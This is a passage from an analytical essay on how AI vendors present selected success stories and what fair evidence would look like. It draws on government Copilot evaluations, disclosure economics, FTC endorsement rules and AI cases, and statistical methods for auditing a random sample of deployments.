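| Summarising | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Emails | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4.0 |

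Copilot helped a lot with summaries in both the diaries and the test. For data analysis, users reported large savings, but people in the test were slower and less accurate with Copilot. Presentations took 42% less time but were much worse, and a vendor could truthfully report only the time saving. With only 11 people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. The adjustment may also be too harsh, because it counts every extra task as worthless when some were probably worth doing.

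The evaluators found no robust evidence that saved time had made the Department for Business and Trade more productive. The department explained that productivity was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* put "No Evidence of Productivity Gains" in its headline, which a hurried reader could take to mean that someone had measured productivity and found no change. Some users said they had spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

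The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without it. After adjusting for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than the 26-minute figure. However, people still reported their own times, users had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues, and nobody had surveyed them before the trial. None of the three evaluations measured how much more work a department got done.

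### What vendors tell public buyers

These departments at least produced figures that others could examine. American public bodies often get less from vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 disclosure forms and found no performance results in 21 of them.

The forms that did contain results were often hard to use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Others described their test data only as internal or proprietary, and none of the reported tests used public data. When a question was open to interpretation, several vendors answered with time savings, which measure output, not quality.

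Vendors had reasons other than weak results for saying little. The completed forms may be public, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors worried about lawsuits and about helping competitors. The coalition that runs the scheme mainly checks whether forms are complete, not whether the answers are accurate, so a vendor gains little by being precise. A missing figure is therefore weak evidence that a product performs badly. Some officials who used the forms had begun to ask follow-up questions when answers were vague, which seems sensible.

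### Failure rates with the same weaknesses

The best-known figure among sceptics is that 95% of corporate AI projects fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences. None of these was a random sample of corporate projects.

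The 95% also has a misleading denominator. The report estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. Most of the 95% had therefore never run a pilot. Among those that had, the success rate was 5 in 20, or 25%. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, a rate of 80%. Even these rates rest on testimony, because the report counted a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives said that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit.

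Larger samples do not solve that problem. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* cites a survey of 4,454 chief executives by the consultancy PwC, in which 56% said they were getting nothing out of AI. It also cites a PwC survey of 50,000 workers, in which 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive. Both groups may be right, since workers can save time without their employers earning or saving any money. But neither survey measured output, so sceptics who quote the first and vendors who quote the second are both relying on self-reports.

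## How audiences read selected examples, and what advertising law requires

Selection misleads only readers who don't allow for it. A buyer who assumes that a vendor publishes its best results, and knows how many it chose from, can discount them. In one well-known economic theory, buyers do this so well that vendors stop selecting and publish everything. Experiments suggest that many people barely discount at all, and US advertising rules are based on that finding.

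### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a seller who knows how good its product is and can withhold facts but cannot lie. Suppose many companies sell support agents, with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and buyers pay according to the rate they expect. If no company published its rate, buyers would expect 50%, so any company above 50% would gain by publishing. Buyers would then expect 25% from the companies still silent, so those above 25% would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

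A success story is true but incomplete, and in this theory a sceptical buyer assumes the worst consistent with it. A buyer who saw eight success stories from 400 deployments would assume a success rate of 2%. A company whose real rate was 50% would then quickly publish the full count.

AI vendors mostly don't behave like this, because the theory needs several assumptions that don't fit them.

| What the theory assumes | What happens with AI showcases |
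|---|---|
| The vendor knows its success rate, and buyers know that it does | A vendor may never have measured results at most of its customers, and buyers can't tell whether it has |
| Publishing the rate costs nothing | Figures can help competitors or invite lawsuits |
| Buyers can check the figure | Outsiders can rarely check how many attempts there were |
| Everyone agrees on what counts as a better result | The vendor can choose among speed, cost, accuracy and satisfaction |
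| Buyers notice what is missing and assume the worst | Many readers consider only what they are shown |

The first assumption matters most. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops partway if some sellers have no information to disclose, because sellers with bad news can hide among them. Suppose half of the companies have never measured their success rates. The other half will publish only rates above about 41%, and buyers who understand the situation will expect about 41% from a silent company. A company with a rate of 5% therefore benefits greatly from staying silent, even though the buyers have reasoned correctly.

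Harm from publishing has a similar effect. If publishing hurts a company as much as a 10-point drop in its success rate would, companies with rates below 20% will not publish them.

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory game that met its main assumptions. One player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. The informed players tended to reveal favourable numbers and withhold unfavourable ones. The guessers were too optimistic about the withheld numbers, so players with unfavourable numbers benefited from staying silent.

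### When a selected sample helps the reader

Selected results can still be informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), by Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares the highest results from a large set with the same number of results drawn at random. If the reader knows about the selection and corrects for it, the selected results can be more or less informative than the random ones, depending on how the errors are distributed.

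Selection can help readers, as the leaderboard scores discussed earlier show. If ten variants are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best score is on average about 1.5σ too high, but a reader who knows there were ten can subtract 1.5σ. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only about 0.59σ, because the best of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw. The corrected score is about as precise as an average of three random ones.

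The advantage disappears if very large overestimates are fairly common. With exponentially distributed errors, for example, the best of ten scores varies about a quarter more than a single score, so the reader would be better off with a randomly chosen one.

Readers cannot correct for selection unless they know how many cases the vendor chose from. When they do know, a disappointing showcase can be very informative. If the largest saving a vendor can find among 400 customers is 3%, a buyer learns that large savings are rare or absent.

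### What people do with selected results

Mutual funds are a convenient test because a fund company usually runs many funds and advertises the best. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and 100th percentile, depending on the period and the comparison group. Past returns are a poor guide to future ones, so the advertisements do little to help investors choose a fund.

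In one experiment described in *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015), people saw an advertisement for two funds that had beaten the stock market, and then said how willing they were to invest in a new fund from the same company. People told that the company ran only those two funds were as willing to invest as people told nothing about how many it ran. People told that these were "2 of 30 funds" were no more willing to invest than people who had seen no past returns. When the advertisement didn't mention the other funds, financial professionals failed to allow for them, just as novices did.

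In a second experiment, which used the well-known company Fidelity, all but one participant agreed that the company probably advertised funds with better-than-average records. But they still gave the advertised returns too much weight unless the advertisement reminded them that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds. Participants who had not seen this number did not think Fidelity had fewer funds, so the reminder worked by making people consider a fact they already roughly knew. The reminder made no significant difference to participants with below-median statistical reasoning.

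In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) made sure participants understood how the numbers they saw were selected. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were paid for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess and hid most or all of the others. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

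In one round, a typical participant saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70 and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

Enke measured the error on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them. Across eight rounds, people who faced selection scored on average about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. Of the participants who answered fairly consistently, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely, and very few made a partial correction.

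Most participants could do the arithmetic, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average error from 0.50 to 0.30. Feedback after each round did not help, and more complicated numbers made participants neglect the missing ones more. An AI case study full of technical detail may therefore distract readers from the missing cases, although Enke tested only abstract numbers.

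Selected results can be more misleading when the people reporting them are more skilled. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people learn about investments from other investors' outcomes and found strong selection neglect, which was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Sophisticated investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the outcomes others see are better than those of projects in general. Expert AI users may create the same problem by giving a model only the tasks that suit it.

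These experiments used students and investors who had little time and small stakes. A company signing a large contract can ask the vendor for its full customer list, though the main difficulty is knowing to ask. The results apply more directly to someone who reads a success story without checking further.

### An endorsement implies a typical result

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against deceptive business practices. In its Endorsement Guides, the FTC explains how it applies that law to testimonials. The Guides are not law, so in a contested case the FTC still has to prove that an advertisement was deceptive.

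Under the Guides, a customer's account of an important result will usually imply that buyers can generally expect the same result. An advertiser needs evidence that they can. Without it, the advertiser should clearly disclose the "generally expected performance in the depicted circumstances" and have evidence for that figure. For example, if customers of the support agent typically resolve 10 more requests per hundred, a story about a customer who resolved 40 more should also state the typical gain of 10.

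The 1980 version of the FTC's endorsement guides protected untypical testimonials if the advertisement clearly disclosed that they had limited applicability, and "results not typical" became the usual wording. The *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) ended this protection, largely because of two studies that the FTC had commissioned.

One study used an advertising booklet for a dietary supplement. When the booklet included testimonials, 71% to 79% of readers thought the supplement would relieve a given complaint, such as pain, in at least about half of users. Without testimonials, 12% to 29% thought so, though part of the difference arose because only the testimonials mentioned specific complaints. When the booklet carried strong, prominent disclaimers, 44.1% to 70.5% of readers still expected at least half of users to benefit. The other study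 covered three kinds of product. Despite a disclaimer, 22.6% to 50.8% of readers expected at least half of new users to get results like those in the testimonials. One of the disclaimers stated that readers were "not likely to have similar results".

The second study also tested the kind of disclosure the FTC now asks for. Some of the weight-loss advertisements stated that the average user lost about 10 pounds in three months.

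| Weight loss in the testimonials | What readers believed new users could expect | Without the average | With the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 36 pounds | At least 20 pounds | 67% | 46% |
| 48 to 72 pounds | At least 40 pounds | 39% | 10% |

Stating the average helped considerably, but 42% of those who saw the more extreme testimonials still expected to lose at least 20 pounds, twice the stated average.

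Advertisers objected that consumers already discount testimonials, and one law firm submitted a telephone survey in which most people expected their own results to differ. The FTC replied that the survey had asked about testimonials in general and had not shown anyone an advertisement. Even so, 31% of those asked about weight-loss programmes expected to do at least as well as the person in the testimonial.

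Trade groups also argued that new companies would not have enough data to know their typical results. The FTC answered that a company should not be able to make a claim through a customer that it could not support if it made the claim directly. The figure for typical results need not be an exact average, and an advertiser can limit it to a group, such as people who have been customers for at least a year, if the advertisement clearly identifies that group. A company without data can still publish general praise that implies no particular result. The FTC has not banned disclaimers, but it doubts that most of them work.

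Taha thinks disclosure is not enough and that regulators should seriously consider banning untypical results from advertisements. For AI, a ban would also exclude first successes, which can be an important sign of what systems will soon do routinely. The FTC's rule for business opportunities, such as work-at-home schemes, is a better model. Sellers who make earnings claims must give the number and percentage of buyers who earned at least that much. Under a similar rule, an AI vendor would have to print, for example, "8 of 400 customers (2%)" beside its success stories. Taha objects that many people misunderstand percentages, but this is less of a worry with corporate buyers.

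### Two FTC cases about AI products

In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado promoted it for a much wider range of material. Readers could not tell from the 98% figure which texts it applied to.

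The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without reliable evidence. Orders of this kind normally last 20 years, but the agency can reopen them. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The agency said the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned what users might do with a product, so its reversal doesn't suggest that the FTC has stopped policing claims about accuracy.

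In August 2025 the agency also sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could replace human sales and customer-service staff. The agency alleged that the company had deceived buyers, many of them small businesses, about how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds.

Neither case tested the harder question of a true success story that the vendor picked because it was unusual.

### Where the rules reach AI case studies

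A customer story on an AI vendor's website fits the FTC's definition of an endorsement well. The definition, in *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), covers any promotional message that readers are likely to take as someone else's views or experience, and the endorser can be an institution. A customer's unprompted review on an independent site is not an endorsement, but it becomes one if the customer also submits it to the vendor and the vendor features it on its homepage. The vendor must disclose connections that readers would not expect, which could include a large discount given for the story.

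Several of the FTC's examples resemble problems with AI showcases. In one, a drug company gives a dermatologist a favourable study and withholds a larger, better one that found no significant benefit. If the dermatologist then calls the product "clinically proven", the company is liable for the claim. An AI vendor would be in a similar position if it gave a famous user its best internal test result and withheld a worse result from a larger test.

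In another example, a paint manufacturer changes its formula after a building contractor has endorsed the paint. The manufacturer must check that the contractor still holds the same view before using the endorsement again, but the contractor's old social media post can stay up if its date is clear. AI vendors replace their models far more often than most paint manufacturers change their formulas, so a case study about last year's model may need the same check.

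It is less certain how the law applies to advertising aimed at business customers. The Air AI suit shows that the FTC will act for small companies, but the agency judges an advertisement by how its intended audience would understand it. For instance, it accepts that nobody takes a casino's jackpot winner for a typical gambler. A vendor could argue that professional buyers likewise know that a case study shows a best case. The mutual fund experiments are evidence against that argument, since the professionals in them knew how advertising works and still failed to account for the selection.

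Research announcements are harder to classify. A scientific paper is not normally an advertisement, even if a company's employees wrote it. In 2013 a US appeals court ruled that a journal article's conclusions on an unsettled scientific question could not count as false advertising. That case was between two makers of a treatment for premature babies and involved a different law, so it is only a rough guide to what the FTC could do. OpenAI's collection of GPT-5 case studies both reports research and promotes a product that the company sells. Calling the cases "curated illustrations" was candid, but if the collection counts as advertising, that phrase has much the same weakness as "results not typical". OpenAI published its later mathematics results with a count of the problems attempted, which is closer to the disclosure described in the Guides.

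Whether the FTC treats a social media post as an endorsement depends on the relationship between the vendor and the person posting. Someone who pays for an AI subscription and praises it online is not an endorser, but someone who regularly receives free products to review is, even if they don't have to say anything about them. The FTC also considers the value of what the person received, the length of the relationship and the prospect of receiving more. Early access to a model or a robotaxi is hard to judge by these criteria, because it may cost the vendor little but be worth a great deal to someone who earns a living from online videos.

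An OpenAI vice-president wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Readers could see that he worked at OpenAI, so he had no hidden connection to disclose. The general ban on deceptive claims could still apply, but the FTC would first have to show that a post about mathematics was promoting a product and that the error would matter to people deciding whether to buy it.

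## Drawing a fair sample of deployments

Before a vendor can state what buyers should generally expect, someone has to measure it. Following up every customer is expensive, but a random sample of a few dozen can give a useful estimate. A third party, such as an auditor, could draw one in five steps:

1. Define the target population.
2. Obtain a sampling frame, which is the list from which to draw the sample.
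3. Divide the list into groups of similar customers, called strata, and draw at random within each.
4. Fix the outcome and the length of follow-up before seeing any results.
5. Report on every customer drawn, including those who cancelled or didn't answer.

The first step, choosing the population, matters because it affects the result. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of US firms were using AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. For the invented company with the support agent, the population could be every customer that has ever installed the agent, or only those that still use it. A new buyer should want the first group, because it includes the customers that stopped using the agent.

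In the third step, the vendor should hand over its list before anyone generates the random numbers. Otherwise the vendor could quietly remove an unhappy customer after learning that the draw had picked it.

The outcome also has to be specific. The auditor might count a deployment as a success if the customer still uses the agent after six months and the agent correctly resolves at least 70 of 100 randomly chosen requests. Small changes in wording can change the result. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A factory that used AI only to draft job advertisements could say no to the first question and yes to the second. A vendor could similarly raise its success rate by choosing its definition of success after seeing the results.

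### What a sample of 50 shows

Suppose 320 of the company's 400 customers are small and 80 are large. The auditor draws one in eight from each group, which gives 40 small customers and 10 large ones. The agent succeeded at 13 of the small ones and 7 of the large ones, or 20 out of 50, so the estimated success rate is 40%.

Another random draw would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. One common method keeps every possible true rate p that is close enough to the observed rate p̂ in a sample of n:

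|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p̂ = 0.4 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The real uncertainty is slightly smaller because the sample covers an eighth of all the deployments.

This interval is wide, but it practically rules out a success rate of 5% or 90%, both of which were compatible with the company's eight success stories. A sample of about 140 customers would make the interval half as wide.

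An auditor who wanted to know more about large customers could draw 25 from each group instead. If the agent succeeded at 8 of the small customers (32%) and 18 of the large ones (72%), the raw rate would be 26 out of 50, or 52%. This is too high, because large customers make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the population. Weighting each group by its share of the population corrects the error:

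0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 72% = 40%

The 40% is the share of customers where the agent works. If large customers receive 80% of all requests, the original sample suggests that the customers where the agent works receive about 63% of requests. An auditor could report either figure, but should decide which one to emphasize before seeing them.

### When some customers don't answer

Suppose that only 30 of the 50 customers answer the auditor, and that the agent succeeded at 20 of those 30. Reporting a success rate of 67% would assume that the agent did equally well at the 20 customers who didn't answer. They may have been silent because they abandoned the agent months ago and no longer employ anyone who remembers it. The rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 40%, if the agent failed at all the silent customers, to 80%, if it succeeded at all of them.

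The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1989 from a basic rule of probability:

P(success) = P(success | answered) × P(answered) + P(success | silent) × P(silent)

The survey provides every term except P(success | silent), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest possible success rates therefore differ by the share of customers who stay silent, here 40 percentage points.

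Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recommend reporting the middle of the range, which is 60% in this case, with a margin that covers both silence and chance. If r is the response rate and N is the number of people who answered, their margin is:

½ × √(r² / N + (1 − r)²)

The margin for the auditor's survey is about 21 points either side. If the auditor asked all 400 customers and 60% answered, there would be no sampling error, but the margin would still be 20 points. The auditor should therefore spend any extra money on reaching the 20 customers who didn't answer rather than on drawing more names.

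These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 election poll in which 1,532 people answered out of more than 113,000 the pollsters called. The poll reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the formula gives about 49 points, and polls rarely miss by nearly that much. Pollsters usually reduce the problem by giving more weight to groups that answered less often, which works only if the people who answer resemble those in the same group who don't. An auditor can't assume this when people may not answer because their deployment failed.

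Partial information can narrow the range without such an assumption. If the company's billing records show that 8 of the 20 silent customers cancelled within six months, those 8 count as failures under the auditor's definition. The highest possible rate then falls from 80% to 64%.

### Where the list could come from

The auditor's sample came from a complete list of customers. Outsiders rarely have one, and each of the alternatives leaves somebody out.

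| List | Whom it covers | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's customer list | The vendor's direct customers | Former customers the vendor has deleted, and people who use the product through another company |
| Procurement records | Everything that one buyer has bought | All other buyers, and AI features that came with other software |
| Usage logs | People who open the product | Customers that bought it and never used it, or left before the logs began |
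| Payment records | Businesses that pay through one card or billing company | Businesses that pay in other ways, and users of free versions |
| Surveys of firms | Firms in general, whether or not they use AI | New firms, and firms that don't answer |

A vendor's own list is the most useful for estimating how often its product works. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how detailed such a list can be. The researchers linked the accounts of organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise to data on their employees' jobs, how many messages those employees sent and what they used the product for. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

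The records leave out people at the same companies who use personal accounts, other plans or software built on OpenAI's models. The analysis of workers covers 1,764 organisations, all of which still had active accounts six months after joining. That restriction is reasonable for a study of how established customers use ChatGPT. An auditor who applied the same rule to the support agent would drop every customer that cancelled in the first six months, and so overestimate the success rate.

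Even a complete customer list covers only companies that chose to buy. Among US public companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with 424 for the median company without an account. A random sample of customers therefore can't show how well a product would work at companies in general.

Usage logs are easy to collect and don't depend on anyone's memory, but they mostly record activity. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard counts anyone who has taken at least one deliberate action in the past 28 days as an active user, whether they tried Copilot once or rely on it all day. Young, a consultant, proposes a way to infer from logs whether people's work has changed, but has tested it only on simulated data. In the meantime, an auditor could use logs to find customers and then measure their results separately.

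Surveys of firms, by contrast, have the advantage of including companies that don't use AI. The largest in the United States is probably the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses a year, chosen at random within each combination of state and industry. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the survey excludes farms, religious organisations and government bodies. The sample for the year to July 2026 came from a 2023 register of businesses, so it missed companies founded later, which may be especially keen to use AI.

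The survey is voluntary, and only about 10% of businesses answered its detailed questions on AI. That was still about 117,000 businesses, so sampling error is tiny. But if 18% of them used AI, Manski's bounds for all the businesses run from about 2% to 92%. The true figure is probably much closer to 18% than to either bound. The Census Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, industry and size, but this would not help if firms that use AI were more willing to answer questions about it than similar firms that don't use it. The published confidence intervals don't cover this kind of error. If a vendor has 400 customers, a general survey would also include only a handful of them.

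Private surveys are much smaller, and their publishers may have an interest in the results. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) points out that the two most-cited surveys of corporate AI use come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The paper compares them with other sources, including payments by more than 70,000 US businesses through the finance company Ramp. The sources disagree partly because they measure different things, but the remaining differences tend to favour the company each publisher has invested in.

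The best public example of a buyer's list is the US government's inventory of its own AI uses. The 2025 inventory had 3,611 entries, of which 1,818 were in use or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to name the vendor and to list a discontinued use for one more year, so recent failures stay visible. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies can also report common tools, such as those for drafting documents or writing code, as general categories, which would hide many ordinary deployments from an auditor.

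These lists would be useful starting points, but none records whether the AI worked. The federal inventory has a field for the "expected benefits" of each use but none for the benefits that agencies measured.

### If random sampling is impossible

Random selection of sites is rare even in academic research. *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis* (Tipton, 2014) cites a review of 273 social experiments, only 7 of which chose their sites at random. Sites often refuse to take part, and researchers may not have a full list of them. Several other designs are still much better than letting the vendor choose.

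#### Consecutive enrolment

Surgeons often report a new operation in a case series, which describes a group of patients without a comparison group. A surgeon could make the operation look safer by leaving out the patients who did badly. A standard checklist for judging case series, reproduced in *Cardiac hydatid disease; a systematic review*, therefore has reviewers check whether the series included patients consecutively and whether it included all of them. Many reports don't make this clear. *Robot-assisted bladder diverticulectomy in adults* reviewed 12 studies of one bladder operation, and in nine of them it was unclear whether the surgeons had included consecutive patients.

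An auditor could do the same with the support agent by setting a start date and following the next 50 customers to install it. This requires no list of existing customers, and it samples new customers, the group a prospective buyer would join. The method assumes that the next 50 customers resemble later ones, which would be wrong if, for example, the company had just begun selling to hospitals.

A company that knows the start date could also delay difficult customers or send its best engineers to the 50 customers in the sample. The auditor can prevent both by picking a past date at random and tracking the customers who signed after it, if their records still exist.

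#### Registering deployments

The vendor could instead list each deployment in a public register when it begins, as drug companies do with trials, and state what outcome will be measured and when. The entry wouldn't have to name the customer, since a description like "a retailer with 200 support staff" would often be enough.

Registration works only if vendors enter every deployment, and experience in surgery suggests that many won't unless they have to. *Navigating uncharted territory in surgical innovation* reviewed 57 studies of new weight-loss operations. Of the 52 published after 2009, when surgeons introduced a framework for evaluating such innovations, only six reported advance registration. The median delay between the first operation on a patient and the first publication was five years, during which other surgeons had no published results to learn from.

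Some surgical registers have done better. A German register of operations performed through the body's natural openings had recorded 3,211 operations by February 2014, while the technique was still fairly new, according to *The Need for Registries in the Early Scientific Evaluation of Surgical Innovations*. Another German register, for pancreatic surgery, gives hospitals a reason to report their failures. Hospitals must submit complete records to gain certification, according to *The pancreatic surgery registry (StuDoQ|Pancreas)*. A trade body could likewise certify only AI vendors that registered every deployment.

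Even a complete register would not recover missing results or make the registered customers resemble companies that have yet to buy.

#### Choosing sites for variety

An auditor who can make only five site visits may do better to pick customers that differ as much as possible in size, industry and the state of their help pages than to draw five at random. If 80 of the 400 customers are large, a random draw of five has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. According to *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020), selecting for variety needs no complete list but depends on the researcher's judgement.

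Synthetic purposive sampling, a method by the political scientists Naoki Egami and Diana Da In Lee, replaces much of that judgement with a calculation. It needs a list of all the sites and their known characteristics. A computer then looks for a small set of sites that can stand in for the rest. It tries to match each site j outside the set with a weighted average of the sites k inside it:

X_j ≈ Σ w_jk X_k

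Here X is a site's list of characteristics, and the weights w_jk for each site j add up to 1. The method discourages choosing very unusual sites. The researchers measure the product's effect at the selected sites, then apply the same weights to those effects to predict the effect at every other site.

Suppose the auditor visits two customers. The first has 100 support staff and 40% of its help pages up to date, and the second has 500 staff and 80% up to date. A third customer, with 300 staff and 60% up to date, is halfway between them. If the agent resolves 10 more requests per hundred at the first customer and 30 more at the second, the method predicts 20 more at the third.

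This assumes that effects change smoothly from one site to the next. If the agent has no effect until 70% of the pages are up to date, it will resolve no extra requests at the first customer, 30 extra at the second and none at the third, but the method would predict 15 at the third. The method also can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as how carefully the staff check the agent's answers. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* splits the possible bias into a part from recorded characteristics and a part from unrecorded ones. Researchers can directly control only the first part through their choice of sites.

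*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) proposes a related method, which selects sites to minimize the average distance from each remaining site to the nearest selected site.

Choosing sites carefully can work better than drawing them at random. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data from South Asia to compare ways of choosing where to test a mobile-money programme. Policies based on randomly chosen sites did much worse than policies based on the best-chosen sites. So did policies based on the sites with the largest expected effects, which a marketing department would probably pick. Choosing the best sites relied on an economic model of how the effects vary, so a wrong model could remove the advantage. A random draw doesn't depend on such a model, and with 50 sites it will usually include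 a good mix anyway.

Tipton offers a compromise for studies of 20 to 60 sites. Researchers use a computer to sort the whole population into groups of similar sites. Within each group, they rank the sites by how typical they are and approach the most typical first. If one refuses, they ask the next. In a reanalysis of an education experiment, this method produced a sample that was closer to the population than the original sample on most characteristics, even when many schools refused. But a similar replacement may still differ from the site that refused in whatever led that site to refuse.

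#### Reweighting a sample that already exists

If someone else has already chosen the sites, researchers can give more weight to those that resemble under-represented parts of the population. Tipton starts from an identity that shows how much this has to achieve. For a sample of n sites from a population of N:

population average = (n / N) × sample average + (1 − n / N) × average of everyone else

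If a vendor publishes eight success stories from 400 deployments, n / N is 2%. The other 98% of the overall result depends on customers nobody measured, and weighting can only estimate their results from those eight.

Tipton's generalisability index measures how closely a sample matches the population. Researchers sort the sites into groups, usually by their estimated chance of being in the sample. If p_j is group j's share of the population and s_j is its share of the sample, the index is:

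Σ √(p_j × s_j)

The score is 1 if the sample matches the population exactly and 0 if the two have no group in common. *Measuring Clinical Trial Generalizability* classifies scores from 0.8 to 1 as highly or very highly representative. The auditor's sample of 25 small and 25 large customers scores 0.95 when the only groups are small and large, so weights can easily correct the mismatch.

In an earlier example, all eight showcase companies had up-to-date help pages, but only 100 of the 400 customers did. When customers are grouped by whether their help pages are up to date, the index is √(0.25 × 1) + √(0.75 × 0), or 0.5. Weighting can't correct this sample, because it includes none of the 300 customers without up-to-date pages. Tipton calls such a gap a coverage error.

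A high score doesn't guarantee that the sample's results are typical either. The index doesn't compare results, so a vendor could score 1 by picking eight successful customers that matched the other 392 in size, industry and help pages. Reweighting assumes that, after accounting for the characteristics researchers recorded, the choice of sites was unrelated to their results, which is plainly untrue of customer stories.

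### Confidentiality, cost and changing models

Vendors have good reason to keep their customer lists private, because competitors could use them to win those customers. But a fair sample doesn't require a public list. The vendor can give the auditor a list that identifies accounts only by number, size and industry. After the auditor draws 50, the vendor can name them under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would publish only totals. OpenAI used a similar safeguard when Chatterji and colleagues studied its public-company customers. They used a random sample of the matching accounts to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information.

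This arrangement lets the vendor leave unhappy customers off the list. The auditor can check for omissions by comparing the number of accounts on the list and their total payments with the vendor's billing records. The auditor also needs the right to contact customers directly, since a vendor that made the introductions could brief them first.

The time an audit takes depends mainly on how the auditor measures success. If checking one deployment takes two working days, a sample of 50 takes 100 days. That is feasible for a vendor with 400 corporate customers or for a government department, but not for one small company. Measuring results from the agent's existing logs would be much faster, if the auditor can check that the logs are accurate.

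A harder problem is that the vendor may replace the model before the study ends. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) explains that a new setting can differ from a study in its population, treatment, outcomes and context. Random sampling of customers deals with the population, but a new model is a different treatment, so results from even a perfect sample of customers using the old model may be a poor guide to the new one.

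The auditor can limit this problem by recording which version each customer used and by surveying small samples repeatedly instead of running one large study. The Census Bureau similarly divides its yearly sample into six panels, contacts a different one every two weeks and returns to each after 12 weeks. For the support agent, an auditor could sample 50 customers each quarter and report the trend.

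Short studies can't show whether a benefit lasts. An auditor could publish each quarter's early results at once and add the six-month results later. The six-month results would probably understate what the newest model can do, but they could still reveal problems that a better model wouldn't solve, such as customers' out-of-date help pages.

### Who could get access

A large buyer can get a fair sample most directly, by making access to the vendor's deployments a condition of the contract. A smaller buyer can still ask to pick its own references at random from the vendor's full customer list. If the agent succeeds at only 40% of customers, five randomly chosen customers will all be successes about 1% of the time. Five satisfied customers chosen this way would therefore be good evidence that the success rate is higher than 40%.

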